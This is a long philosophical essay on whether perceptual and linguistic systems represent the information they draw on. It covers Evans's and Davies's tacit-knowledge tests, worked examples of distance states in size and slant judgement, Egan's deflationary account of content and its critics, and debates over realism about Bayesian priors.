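Evans did not think that the 20 states were beliefs. A rat that has been ill after eating some food will avoid it and do nothing more about it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also keep it away from their family, or take small doses to build up resistance. For Evans, a belief can serve indefinitely many projects, but a speaker's state for a name contributes only to understanding and producing sentences. A distance state that served judgements of size and slant as well as reaching would fall between the two, because it would have more uses than the state for a name, but the viewer might not be able to use it in planning or conversation.

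### Davies's condition on causes

A speaker can also lose several sentences together without using T2, as the philosopher Martin Davies pointed out in 1987. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, recounts his example. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in memory cells arranged in ten rows and ten columns. The cells need two nutrients, one of which flows along the rows and the other along the columns. If the flow to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences containing one name, as T2 predicts. Yet this speaker uses T1, with a separate entry for each sentence. The supply lines have the right layout for T2, but they are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

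Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose that people start using "a" as a name for Harry. A speaker with one state for the name can reinterpret all ten sentences that use the name by changing that state, whereas the speaker with 100 cells has to rewrite ten.

Revision can also distinguish T2 from a third theory, T3, which builds the rule for combining names with predicates into each predicate's axiom instead of stating it once as a general rule. Suppose the convention changed so that Fa now denied that John was bald, and every other sentence changed in the same way. A speaker who used T2 would need one revision, while a speaker who used T3 would need ten.

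The blog post raises the question of why another nutrient story could not defeat the new test. One is easy to construct. Suppose the speaker with 100 cells has a device that, whenever one cell changes, makes the matching change to the other cells in its row. This speaker would revise names exactly as T2 predicts, but would still understand each sentence by consulting a separate cell.

The copying device shows that revision is an unreliable test, but it does not satisfy the condition Davies was testing for. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, quotes a later statement of that condition, from 1990, which concerns how the speaker gets from a sentence to its meaning. For each group of similar transitions, such as the ten from sentences containing "a" to thoughts about John, there must be "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". The copying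 device is not such a factor, because it does nothing while the speaker listens to a sentence. An experimenter could find this out by interfering during listening. Budding explains that changing a common factor changes every output that depends on it, while changing one memorised pair of input and output affects only that pair.

Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could meet the condition. Such a network responds to the word "coffee" with one pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs may share no single property that could engage one mechanism. Budding replies that similar patterns can be enough, and cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model's stored information about a landmark's location. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin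 also describes people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. If one edit changes the model's responses to differently worded prompts, that is good evidence that the responses share a cause, though Budding calls the case for tacit knowledge preliminary.

The relaxed condition also matters for distance. A brain's response to a tree 10 m away may differ slightly in pattern from its response to a bus at the same distance. If the condition required identical patterns, almost no neural system would have a distance state. It is more reasonable to count the two patterns as the same distance state if they affect later judgements in the same way.

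### Level 1.5

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke (1986) proposed that claims of this kind belong at a "level 1.5" in Marr's scheme, between the function that a system computes and the algorithm it runs. A claim at this level identifies the information that the process draws on.

Suppose one system applies the size formula by multiplying the visual angle by the distance, and another by looking up the logarithms of the two numbers, adding them and converting the sum back. These are different algorithms, but both draw on the object's distance. A third system, which uses Kim's binocular ratio, gives the same answer without drawing on a value for distance. A claim at level 1.5 therefore groups the first two systems and excludes the third. Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* similarly describes models of competence as picking out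 a class of algorithms with important properties in common.

A mediated explanation of perceived size is easiest to defend as a claim at this level, because its supporters have to show that the system draws on distance but don't have to know how it multiplies. Davies's condition makes the claim testable, since a state that carries information about distance should be a common cause of the judgements that depend on it.

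A system can draw on a distance without representing the formula. The distance changes from moment to moment, so the system needs a state that can take different values, but the formula never changes and could be built into the system's wiring. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (de Sousa, 1991) raises this issue about Marr's theory of edge detection, in which vision finds edges by taking the second derivative of brightness across the image. Vision seems to lie between a falling stone, which conforms to an equation without knowing it, and a cook who knows the memorised recipe he follows. De Sousa draws on the philosopher Robert Cummins, who argued that a system can execute a program without containing any representation of it.

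*Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that listeners explicitly represent the structure of the sentence they are hearing, but finds little or no evidence that they represent the principles of grammar in the same sense. Similarly, a viewer could represent how far away a tree is without representing the rule that connects distance with size.

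### One distance state or several routes

Suppose a viewer has three cues to distance (vergence, texture and height in the image) and makes three kinds of judgement that depend on distance: how tall an object is, how much it slants, and how far to reach for it. If each cue is linked separately to each judgement, there are nine links. If all the cues feed one distance state, which then feeds all the judgements, there are six. This is a smaller version of Evans's language, with cues and judgements in place of names and predicates.

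Positing a shared state yields exact predictions. Suppose a viewer's eyes are 6 cm apart and the centre of a card is 50 cm away. The card leans back, so that its top edge is 10 cm higher than its bottom edge and 5 cm farther away. The visual angle A is about 10/50 = 0.2 radian. The leaning card produces slightly different images in the two eyes. This difference, the *disparity* δ between the top and bottom edges, is about bd/D², where b is the separation of the eyes, d is the difference in depth between the edges, and D is the distance to the card's centre. Here δ is about 6 × 5/50² = 0.012 radian.

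A system with a value for D can work backwards to the card's height, AD, and the difference in depth, δD²/b. Dividing the difference in depth by the height gives the tangent of the slant, δD/(bA), which is 0.5 for this card, or 27 degrees from upright. Suppose an experimenter switches the distance state from 50 to 60 cm without changing the eyes or the light that reaches them.

| Judgement | How it depends on D | State at 50 cm | State at 60 cm |
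|---|---|---|---|
| Height | AD | 10 cm | 12 cm |
| Reach | D | 50 cm | 60 cm |
| Slant | Its tangent is δD/(bA) | 27° | 31° |

A single change of 20% accounts for all three shifts. If the routes were separate, the experimenter could find a state that changed the judged height to 12 cm but left the reach at 50 cm and the slant at 27 degrees.

Changing a cue would not be an adequate substitute for interfering inside the system. Prism glasses can make the eyes converge on the card as they normally would at 60 cm. All three judgements might then shift by the amounts in the table even if the routes were separate, because the three vergence links would receive the same misleading signal. The same problem can arise inside the system if the experimenter changes a state that only registers vergence. To rule this out, the experimenter should repeat the disturbance when texture is the only cue. The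 judgements should still shift if the disturbed state is a distance state, but not if it only registers vergence.

Learning offers a gentler test, along the lines of Davies's revision. Someone who wears the prism glasses can practise touching the card until their reach is correct again. If practice has corrected the distance that vergence produces in a shared state, the judged height should also return to 10 cm and the slant to 27 degrees, although the person never practised judging either. This transfer would be evidence of a common cause, though we would again need texture to tell distance from vergence. A failure to transfer would be less informative, because practice may have changed only the command to the hand, at a stage after the shared state.

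A brain injury that impaired all three judgements would be even weaker evidence, since the three routes might only depend on the same blood vessel, as the cells in Davies's example depend on the same nutrients. Activity in the same brain area during all three tasks would also be weak evidence, because the area might do a different job in each task. McClamrock notes that one kind of air valve is a choke when it sits above a carburettor's fuel jets and a throttle when it sits below them. The sizes of the shifts are therefore much better evidence than the fact that the judgements change together.

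Experimenters can change a single state this precisely in an artificial network, but rarely in a person's brain. Interchange interventions, which copy a state from one run of the network into another, are a version of the same test.

### Whether a shared cause is a representation

A successful experiment of this kind would show that the judgements share a cause, and that it affects each of them as the geometry of distance requires. Wright's main objection to Evans is that causal structure of this sort gives no reason to attribute information about meaning to the speaker. A theorist could keep T1's list of 100 sentences and add the purely physiological claim that one brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence that contains a. The resulting theory would predict the same patterns of learning and loss as T2 without crediting the speaker with the information that a stands for John.

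Wright also points out that T2 has 21 axioms, although Evans needs only 20 states. A speaker with the states Evans describes for names and predicates can already combine names with predicates, so the rule for combining them has no state of its own. At least for T2, then, causes and axioms do not match as neatly as Evans's proposal suggests. T3 has 20 axioms, so it would do better in this respect.

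Wright's main objection also applies to the card. A theorist could say that height, reach and slant all depend on an internal state X in the way the table shows, without saying that X stands for distance, and the predictions would be the same. A defender of representation can reply that height varies with X and depth with X squared, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence for one state to enter these calculations in just the right ways if it had nothing to do with distance. This is a good reason to mention distance when explaining why the system gets things right, but a weaker reason to conclude that X represents distance, since the explanation could be that evolution or learning adjusted the effects of X to suit the viewer's surroundings.

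Budding accepts part of the objection, holding that the inputs and outputs must have meanings but the common factors between them need not have meanings of their own. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and denies that tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, because speakers need not grasp the axioms and cannot use them as reasons. This is a serious objection to using the word "knowledge", but it threatens claims about vision less, since the visual system might represent a distance that the viewer does not know.

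In place of Evans's account, Wright suggests starting from a design problem, such as how a pigeon could find its way home. A theorist first works out a program that would solve the problem and then investigates how real pigeons embody it. The states in the pigeon's brain need not correspond one to one with the program's axioms. But Wright admits that philosophers urgently need to clarify what it means for a system to "embody" information.

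An example that de Sousa takes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter shows why a shared cause is not enough for representation. A computer starts to slow down badly at around 35 users. The machine stores no number 35 that someone could change to 60 to fix this. The limit results from how the whole system is set up. Adding memory would raise it for many mixtures of users and programs, so the amount of memory is a common cause of these slowdowns, but it does not represent the number of users. To show that X represents distance, a philosopher would need a theory of content that distinguishes X from the computer's memory.

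## Whether a state that does the work is thereby about distance

Suppose experimenters have found a state like X in some viewer, and that switching it from its value for 50 cm to its value for 60 cm raises the judged height of a 10 cm card to 12 cm. Philosophers could accept this and still disagree about whether the state represents distance. Some think it does, as a matter of fact about the viewer, while others think "distance" is a description theorists find useful.

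Frances Egan defends the second view, most fully in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). In a *Brains Blog* precis of the book, Egan claims that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it represents, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that theorists always have practical reasons for attributing one content rather than another.

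### Content as a gloss

Egan accepts that the states themselves exist. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* uses the example of a device that adds. One mapping groups the device's physical conditions into states, ignoring differences that don't affect how it works. A second pairs these states with numbers. The device adds if going into the states paired with 2 and 3 causes it to go into the state paired with 5. The states are as real as genes, which biologists also pick out by what they cause.

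In the same way, a viewer's visual system multiplies if the states paired with 0.2 and 50 cause the state paired with 10. Egan calls these numbers the *mathematical content* of the states. The states' *cognitive content* is that 0.2 is a visual angle and 50 a distance in centimetres. Egan treats this cognitive content as a gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory.

The argument for treating it this way relies on Marr's theory of edge detection. Before the filter in this theory takes the second derivative of brightness (the rate at which the rate of change is itself changing), it blurs the image slightly. Suppose that eight neighbouring points have intensities of

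10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50.

We can blur this row by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's value. The middle of the row becomes 10, 20, 40, 50, and the second differences of the blurred row are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. They change sign exactly where the intensity jumps, and such a change often marks the boundary of an object.

But the arithmetic would be the same if the eight numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, and the change of sign would then mark a sudden noise. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan suggests that each of the senses may well contain a filter of this kind. The filter would also compute the same function on a planet where light behaved differently, although it might not help anyone see there. Egan concludes that the mathematical function, not anything in the scene, identifies the mechanism.

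A thought experiment extends the point to depth. Visua is a mechanism that computes depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, and its states vary with the edges of objects. Twin Visua is physically identical, but light on its planet behaves so that the same states vary with shadows, and animals there navigate by tracking shadows. A textbook author who wants one description for readers on both planets has to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. The new edition sells badly on Earth because readers want to know how animals see edges. Egan concludes that the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on the audience, since both editions describe the same mechanism and computations.

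We can construct a similar case for distance. Suppose that the air on another planet bends light so that the value of X that corresponds to 60 cm here corresponds to 50 cm there, and that the inhabitants have shorter arms, so that the command that moves a human hand to 60 cm moves theirs to 50 cm. They reach successfully using the same internal arithmetic as we do. A theorist here would say that the state represents 60 cm, and a theorist there would say 50 cm. On Egan's view, neither theorist has discovered something about the state that the other has missed.

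Egan does include facts about the surroundings in the theory. What she calls its *ecological component* includes the fact that X normally varies with distance, which helps to explain why the viewer usually gets sizes right. But in her view such facts never single out one content. A frog's visual system goes into a certain state when a fly passes, and the frog's tongue shoots out. The state correlates equally well with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A biologist interested in the frog's place in its habitat will choose "fly" as the content, and one interested in how its eyes work will choose "small dark moving thing". X likewise correlates with the object's distance, with the arm movement needed to touch it and, when vergence is the only cue, with the angle between the eyes.

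Egan can still say that X is sometimes wrong. Suppose prism glasses set X to 60 when the card is 50 cm away. The viewer's visual system multiplies 0.2 by 60 and correctly gets 12. It has done its usual mathematical task, but this time that isn't enough to judge the card's size correctly, so we say it has misrepresented the distance. A system that multiplied 0.2 by 50 and got 11 would have made a different kind of mistake, which a theorist could identify without knowing anything about the card.

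The philosopher Mohan Matthen thinks this leaves something out. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen considers someone who sees a trick of the light as a sphere, cups a hand to pick it up, and expects it to roll if it is on a slope. People have learned that spheres roll, not that things which look like spheres roll, so to explain the expectation we have to say that the person took the thing to be a sphere. This is a good argument about the outcome of seeing, which connects with what people know. It applies less well to a distance that the visual system uses only to determine size, because the state involved may have no connection with anything the person has learned about distant things.

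### What realists ask of a distance state

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) makes accuracy central to representation. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge holds that representations by nature have conditions for being correct or incorrect, so we can't replace them with states that merely carry information or reliably vary with something. He thinks representation begins with *perceptual constancy*, the ability to represent something as the same despite large changes in sensory stimulation. A system that lacks constancies only registers what is happening at its surface.

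For X, this means that a state that tracked only the turn of the eyes would not be enough. The viewer would have to represent 50 cm as the same distance whether vergence or texture indicates it, and also when the light is dim. On this account, X is wrong when it represents an object as 50 cm away and the object isn't.

Size constancy, however, does not require distance constancy. Someone who uses the horizon ratio and has no state for distance will see a tree as the same height from 10 m and from 40 m, and so satisfies Burge's condition for representing height. Burge and Burge (2022) say the scientific consensus is that people perceptually represent both an object's size and its distance, but do not perceive the features of the retinal image. That consensus about what people represent does not establish that vision uses the distance to obtain the size.

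Nicholas Shea gives a more specific account of where content comes from in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts from outcomes that a system produces reliably because a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised the behaviour that leads to them. On his account, the content of an internal state depends on the correlations that explain how the system achieves these outcomes.

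Replying to Egan, Shea gives the example of a rat that sets off from a place in a maze and finds food, while a certain cell in its brain is firing. The firing correlates with the rat's being at that place, with a black dot on the floor, and with the angles between the landmarks the rat can see. But the rat got the food because of where it started, so the cell represents that place. The dot is relevant to the explanation only because it is at that place. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents a fly, since a fly's being black does nothing to keep the frog alive.

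A child reaches for a cup 50 cm away and gets it. Given how far the child's hand went, the reach succeeded because the cup was 50 cm away, and this success makes the child more likely to reach the same way again. If the state X controlled the reach, X represents distance.

The case is harder if X serves only judgements of size, because then the success depends directly on the cup's size. Shea's rule is that such intermediate states represent conditions in the world that combine in the same way as the states combine inside the system. States for 0.2 and 50 cause a state for 10, and an object that spans 0.2 radian at 50 cm is 10 cm tall, so distance fits the rule. But in a system with no other cue, the angle between the eyes would fit too, since Kim's binocular ratio gives size directly from that angle. If texture can also set X, distance still fits every case but the angle does not. The argument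 that X represents distance is therefore stronger the more cues can set X and the more tasks it serves.

Shea allows for error by requiring only that the object be more likely to be at 50 cm when X is 50. Suppose a tenth of all objects are at 50 cm, but nine tenths of the objects that set X to 50 are. X then correlates strongly with that distance, but when it is set to 50 it is still wrong one time in ten.

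Egan objects that Shea's preference for direct causes of success reflects a theorist's idea of a good explanation. Shea replies that longer texts are usually harder to explain, but a text's length depends on how many words it has, not on how hard it is to explain. Similarly, which conditions caused the child's success doesn't depend on anybody's interests. This seems right, but Egan could accept all these causal facts and still deny that they constitute content. Shea also argues that correlations alone don't determine which of the things a system reliably does count as successes, whereas the history of learning or selection does. Egan instead takes the successes from the theorist's description of the ability to be explained.

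William Ramsey asks instead what job the state does. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), as Egan describes it, he argues that an internal state should count as a representation only if it works enough like a familiar one, such as a map. Otherwise it is a "mere causal relay", and counting relays as representations would make nearly everything a representation.

The Watt governor, which regulates steam engines, shows how demanding this requirement is. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. The angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed and adjusts the flow of steam accordingly, much as X varies with distance and adjusts judged size accordingly. Ramsey denies that the arms represent speed, though other philosophers disagree.

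Ramsey's positive example is a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove with the same shape as the tunnel. The groove guides the car by resembling the tunnel, as a map guides a walker, and if the groove bent the wrong way, the car would hit the wall. The groove can therefore misrepresent the tunnel, whereas a relay set off by something unusual has merely had an unusual cause.

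To meet this standard, X would probably have to belong to a set of states whose relations match the relations between distances, and the viewer would have to use those relations. The simulated catcher that sprinted with its back to the ball is a plausible case, because its internal estimate stood in for the unseen ball. A viewer who judges the size of a card in plain sight may never need such a stand-in.

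Critics find the standard too loose as well as too strict. Egan reports one complaint that a key would represent its lock, since their shapes match. She also rejects Ramsey's worry that her own account leaves only relays. She argues that a successful explanation of representing must at some point stop appealing to representation, just as the biochemistry of life doesn't appeal to a life force.

### Whether the mathematics can stand alone

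Egan's position depends on being able to say which states there are and what they compute without mentioning what they are about. Most of her recent critics doubt that this is possible.

The philosopher Johan Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be part of a theory. Scientists must distinguish states by their content, and something other than the scientists' convenience must determine that content. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk 2025) argues that a study of macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each of the monkeys' face cells responded roughly as though it computed a weighted sum of these numbers, using its own set of weights. Some cells gave most weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that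 both types of cell compute the same function and differ only in content.

This conclusion is doubtful, because sums with different weights are different functions. If a simplified face has a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 5, a cell that weights shape by 1 and appearance by 0 gives 3, and a cell with the reverse weights gives 5. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle sets the weights, which experimenters find only by observing what each cell responds to. But a weight is part of the function no matter how someone discovers it. Egan can therefore distinguish the two types of cell by their mathematics.

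Heemskerk gives a more useful account of what determines content, on which a state can represent only what the rest of the system can read from it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it connects to respond to any rate above 50 as though it were 50. An experimenter could tell green from blue by recording from the first neuron, but the animal couldn't. Similarly, if X differed between 2 m and 4 m but every process that used X treated the two values alike, X would represent at most that the object was 2 m or more away. The system sets this limit, not the theorist, but the limit doesn't always narrow the possible contents to one. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they themselves could read from the cells, and that further tests are needed to show whether the monkey's brain reads them the same way.

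Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, argues that the mathematical function a system computes can itself depend on content. His *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes an electrical gate that gives a low voltage only when both of its inputs are low. The inputs come from two pressure sensors on a robot's gripping surface. If high voltage stands for pressure, the gate signals pressure when either sensor is pressed, so it computes OR. If low voltage stands for pressure instead, the same physical gate signals pressure only when both sensors are pressed, so it computes AND.

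The size formula has the same ambiguity. Suppose a circuit adds voltages, so that inputs of 1 and 2 give 3. If the voltages stand for lengths, the circuit has added two lengths. But if they stand for the base-10 logarithms of an angle and a distance, it has multiplied an angle of 10 by a distance of 100 to get 1,000. So whether the circuit multiplies an angle by a distance depends on something outside the circuit.

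Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* grants that outside facts matter but says that they are causal. Once we specify how the gate responds to each voltage and how the voltages affect the arm, we don't need content to determine the function. This answers the claim that the function depends on content, but the causal connections that make the circuit a multiplier of angles and distances are largely the ones Shea would cite to show that one of its inputs represents distance. So Egan and Shea agree on which facts matter but disagree about whether those facts constitute content.

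Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a similar argument about vehicles. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with something they suspect the brain represents, such as a feature of the stimulus. They then revise their ideas about the vehicle and its content together, perhaps deciding that the timing of a neuron's firing matters and not its rate. Since neuroscientists use content to find vehicles, Mace and Roskies think it arbitrary to be a realist about one and not the other.

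In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the feature an experimenter varies is one of the objective facts that help to determine a content, but is not yet a content itself. Its relation to the vehicle is part of the theory. A provisional label can also guide a search without being essential to what the search finds. This reply is persuasive as far as discovery goes. A researcher who found X by varying distance could afterwards define X by its effects on judged height, reach and slant, and would not need the word "distance" to identify it again.

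Nico Orlandi's review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), questions the thought experiments. Egan says that the same kind of state could have had another content, but realists dispute whether the filter in the eye and an identical filter in the ear are in states of the same kind. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and Orlandi takes this to show that what an instrument measures depends on the context in which it works. Orlandi also finds the argument from the frog unconvincing. If we can't say precisely what the frog's state represents, it doesn't follow that the state represents nothing, or that what it represents depends on our interests.

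The second objection seems right. Vague content is still content, and "roughly how far away the object is" would be precise enough for most explanations of judged size. The barometer example is less decisive, because Egan can agree that the instrument measures height in an aircraft and pressure in a garage, and add that one description of its mechanism explains both uses.

Egan's comparison of content with temperature scales has a different weakness. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and she suggests that two contents can pick out one underlying state as these two numbers pick out one temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers name the same property of water, whereas contents suited to different environments name different things. The objection applies to the planet with the bent light. 60 cm and 50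 cm are different lengths, and someone who exchanged them would misplace the card by 10 cm. Egan can still say that the two contents describe one state by its usual causes in two places, but then the comparison with scales does little to support her.

### Which disagreements an experiment could affect

Everyone in this debate requires a vehicle, an internal state that carries the content. Egan holds that a theory is not committed to representations until it describes the structures and processes inside the system, so a good fit between the size formula and people's judgements would not give her a reason to add even a gloss about distance. If experiments showed that no state of the viewer behaved like X, Egan, Shea, Burge and Ramsey would all have to give up the claim that this viewer represents distance in working out size.

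Experiments could also show which realist conditions X meets. The texture-only check that distinguishes a distance state from a vergence state would also test Burge's condition. To test Heemskerk's, a researcher would measure which differences in X have downstream effects. To test Ramsey's, the researcher could ask the viewer to look at a card, close both eyes, step forward and then reach for it. A reach that was right for the new distance would suggest that the viewer had updated an internal stand-in for the card, though the researcher would need to rule out other senses and practised movements as explanations.

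Shea's condition concerns history, which is hard to examine in an adult. But an experimenter could raise an animal, or train an artificial network, in surroundings where the usual links between cues and distance did not hold. Suppose that during training a device moved each target, just before the hand arrived, to the place indicated by the eyes' vergence. Vergence would then always predict the correct reach, though the target's original distance often would not. Because the feedback would reward reaching to the indicated place, Shea would have less reason to say that the resulting state represented how far away the target was when the animal saw it.

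If X met a realist's conditions, no such result would decide between that realist and Egan. Both would predict the same effects of switching X and of wearing prism glasses. They would also agree on what would happen on the planet with the bent light, including where every hand would land. They would differ only on whether the two populations share a kind of state, and that depends on how cognitive science ought to classify states.

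Egan presents her view as an account of how computational theories actually work, so evidence about how researchers classify states also bears on that question. If they regularly grouped together distance states that compute different functions, say in a bat that uses echoes and a monkey that uses its eyes, and if laws about errors or learning held for the whole group, then classifying by content would capture laws that classifying by mathematics could not. Heemskerk was looking for a case like this, but the face cells, which differ in their weights, do not provide one.

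## Priors and uncertainties in Bayesian accounts of perception

Besides features of the scene, such as distance and illumination, many current models of perception posit quantities that concern the viewer's information about the scene, such as how reliable a cue is. These *Bayesian* models treat perception as working out which scenes are probable given the stimulus, an idea their supporters often trace to Helmholtz. When such a model predicts people's judgements well, we can ask, as with distance, whether the perceiving system represents the model's probabilities.

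### Combining two cues

Suppose that one cue indicates that a tree is 10 m away and another that it is 14 m away. Both cues are noisy. Over many looks at the same tree, the first cue's readings would vary with a standard deviation of 2 m and the second's with a standard deviation of 1 m. The most precise compromise weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). The inverse variances are 1/4 and 1, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate is

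0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2 m.

The variance of this estimate is 1/(1/4 + 1) = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.9 m, smaller than that of either cue. As Colombo and Seriès (2012) explain in *Bayes in the Brain*, the rule assumes that the two cues' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that all distances were equally probable beforehand.

If some distances are more probable than others, the model also needs a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before the stimulus arrives. Suppose that trees in this park usually stand about 8 m from the path, with a standard deviation of 2 m. A bell-shaped prior with these values acts like a third cue and lowers the distance estimate from 13.2 m to 12.3 m. If the tree spans 0.1 radian, its estimated size drops from 1.32 m to 1.23 m.

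A system with no state that represents variance could still arrive at 13.2 m. It would need only two fixed connections, one that multiplies the first reading by 0.2 and one that multiplies the second by 0.8. This works until the cues' reliability changes. If fog raises the second cue's standard deviation to 4 m, the correct weights swap and the same readings should give 10.8 m, but the fixed connections still give 13.2 m. A table with an entry for every pair of readings at every level of fog would give the right answer in both conditions, again without a state that represents variance.

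Neurons might weight cues by their reliability without consulting a table. Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025) describes a scheme in which each neuron has a preferred value. The estimate is the average of these values, weighted by how many spikes each neuron produces, and more spikes mean a smaller variance. Suppose that the first cue produces 10 spikes centred on 10 m and the second produces 40 centred on 14 m. Pooling them gives 50 spikes centred on 13.2 m. If 40 spikes stand for a variance of 1, then 10 stand for 4 and 50 stand for 0.8, as the formula requires. If fog weakened the neural response to the second cue, that cue would automatically have less influence. The number of spikes acts as a weight here, but it would do so even if no later process used it for anything else, such as deciding whether to take a second look.

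### Realists and instrumentalists

Rescorla defends *realism* about Bayesian models. On this view, if a model explains people's judgements well, we have good reason to believe that those people have states at least roughly like the ones it posits, including a prior, and that these states cause the percept. According to *instrumentalism*, the model is only a useful device for predicting judgements, and the mind works as if it contained such states. Rescorla's basic argument is that the success of physics gives us reason to believe in subatomic particles, so anyone who accepts particles but not priors must explain why the two cases differ.

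Colombo and Seriès find a difference in how researchers test the models. Their main example is an experiment by Ernst and Banks (2002), in which people judged which of two ridges was taller. They touched the ridges, looked at them with one of four levels of visual noise, or did both. Ernst and Banks measured the variance of the judgements for each sense alone, used the formula to predict the variance for both together, and found that the prediction closely matched the variance they measured.

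Colombo and Seriès point out that this compares people's performance with the best possible and involves no evidence about the process. The model's flat prior and its rule for penalizing errors were mathematically convenient, and no data about the participants supported the penalty rule. They also cite Maloney and Mamassian (2009), who showed that an observer can match the best performance by learning a table through trial and reward. Colombo and Seriès conclude that instrumentalism is the right attitude for now, though better tests could change this. That seems fair for the ridge experiment, because its four noise levels count against a single fixed pair of weights but not against a table that takes the noise into account.

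The philosopher Ned Block gives a different reason for instrumentalism, and Rescorla discusses it at length. Evolution favours behaviour that suits an uncertain world, but organisms need not represent probabilities to behave that way. Block's example is an experiment in which researchers divided each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. This is the right strategy according to decision theory, yet pea plants have no nervous system.

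Rescorla replies that the plants respond to real variability in the soil, and that nobody has produced a Bayesian model of root growth with a definite prior and accurate numerical predictions. I think this answers the comparison with human vision, where such models exist. But the plants show that responding sensibly to variability is, by itself, weak evidence of a state that represents it.

Orlandi takes a position between these two in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*. On this view, a successful model may well describe something real in the visual system, but a prior is only a bias in the wiring. It could be a connection between two groups of neurons that makes the second more likely to fire when the first does. Orlandi accepts that the final percept is a representation, but gives three reasons for denying that priors are. Priors make some percepts more likely without acting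 as premises. They do not show up in the viewer's conscious knowledge or other thinking outside perception. And they resist contrary evidence, since illusions persist even when we know they are illusions.

The last reason is not decisive, because Rock's theory, in which the visual system has its own premises, also predicts that illusions will persist. Orlandi's view may have changed. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, note that Orlandi suggested in a 2018 paper that a system that updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule fits a representational account.

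Williams and Drayson argue that this debate conflates two distinctions, one between mechanistic and "black-box" Bayesian models and the other between models that are true of the world and models that are merely useful. A black-box model relates inputs to outputs without describing what happens between them. Such a model can be true, although philosophers tend to assume that it must be a mere tool. For example, biologists explain why some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years by noting that these cycles coincide less often with those of other species. This explanation can be true although no cicada calculates primes. Conversely, someone could regard a detailed model of neural inference as a useful fiction.

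If they are right, the discovery that viewers have no state for variance would not turn the inverse-variance rule into a mere predictive device. The rule could still explain why judgements based on two cues are as precise as they are. This removes a reason for thinking that a good explanation must posit such a state, but it does not tell us whether viewers have one. (Egan could add that even if they do, calling it a variance is a gloss.)

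### Changing one element at a time

Since a table can reproduce any one set of judgements, researchers have looked for evidence in how judgements change. A navigation experiment, which Rescorla treats as a model case, changed the reliability of a cue. People who track their position by sensing their own movement often go past their target. One explanation is that they add up their speed imperfectly, so some of the distance is lost. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018) proposed instead that people have a prior favouring slow speeds, which makes them underestimate how far they have gone.

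Suppose the prior for speed is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4 m/s. Someone moves at 2 m/s towards a target 16 m away and judges speed from the flow of the ground past the eyes. If the flow indicates speed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the estimate is 1.88 m/s, and the person stops after 17 m. If the ground has fewer visible elements and the standard deviation rises to 2 m/s, the prior has more influence, so the estimate falls to 1.6 m/s and the person stops after 20 m. A leak would cause the same error on both kinds of ground.

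In virtual reality experiments that varied the density of elements on the ground, people overshot more when the ground was sparse, by about as much as the model predicted. The model also explains why people stop short of very distant targets. As they travel, they become less certain of their position, and eventually the chance of being at the target is greatest before they reach it.

These results are good evidence against the leak but weaker evidence for a prior, because a system that simply assumed a lower speed whenever the flow was sparse would overshoot in the same way. It would need another rule to make it stop short of distant targets, perhaps one based on elapsed time. Rescorla replies that such suggestions deserve attention only when someone develops them into models that predict as much as the Bayesian one. This is reasonable advice about which model to prefer at present, but developed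 rivals may be missing partly because researchers have put their effort elsewhere.

Rescorla's other main argument is that priors change with experience. In a study by Petzschner and Glasauer (2011), people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Each session used mostly short, mostly medium or mostly long distances, and people's reproductions drifted towards the session's average. For example, if people give their reading of the distance a weight of 0.8 and the session's average a weight of 0.2, they reproduce 10 m as 9.4 m when the average is 7 m and as 10.6 m when it is 13 m. A realist can say that the prior has moved to match recent experience. Block thinks whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change in it, but Rescorla objects that this gives no reason to expect the particular change observed. Learning from reward does not easily explain the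 change either, because people received feedback only during a few practice trials.

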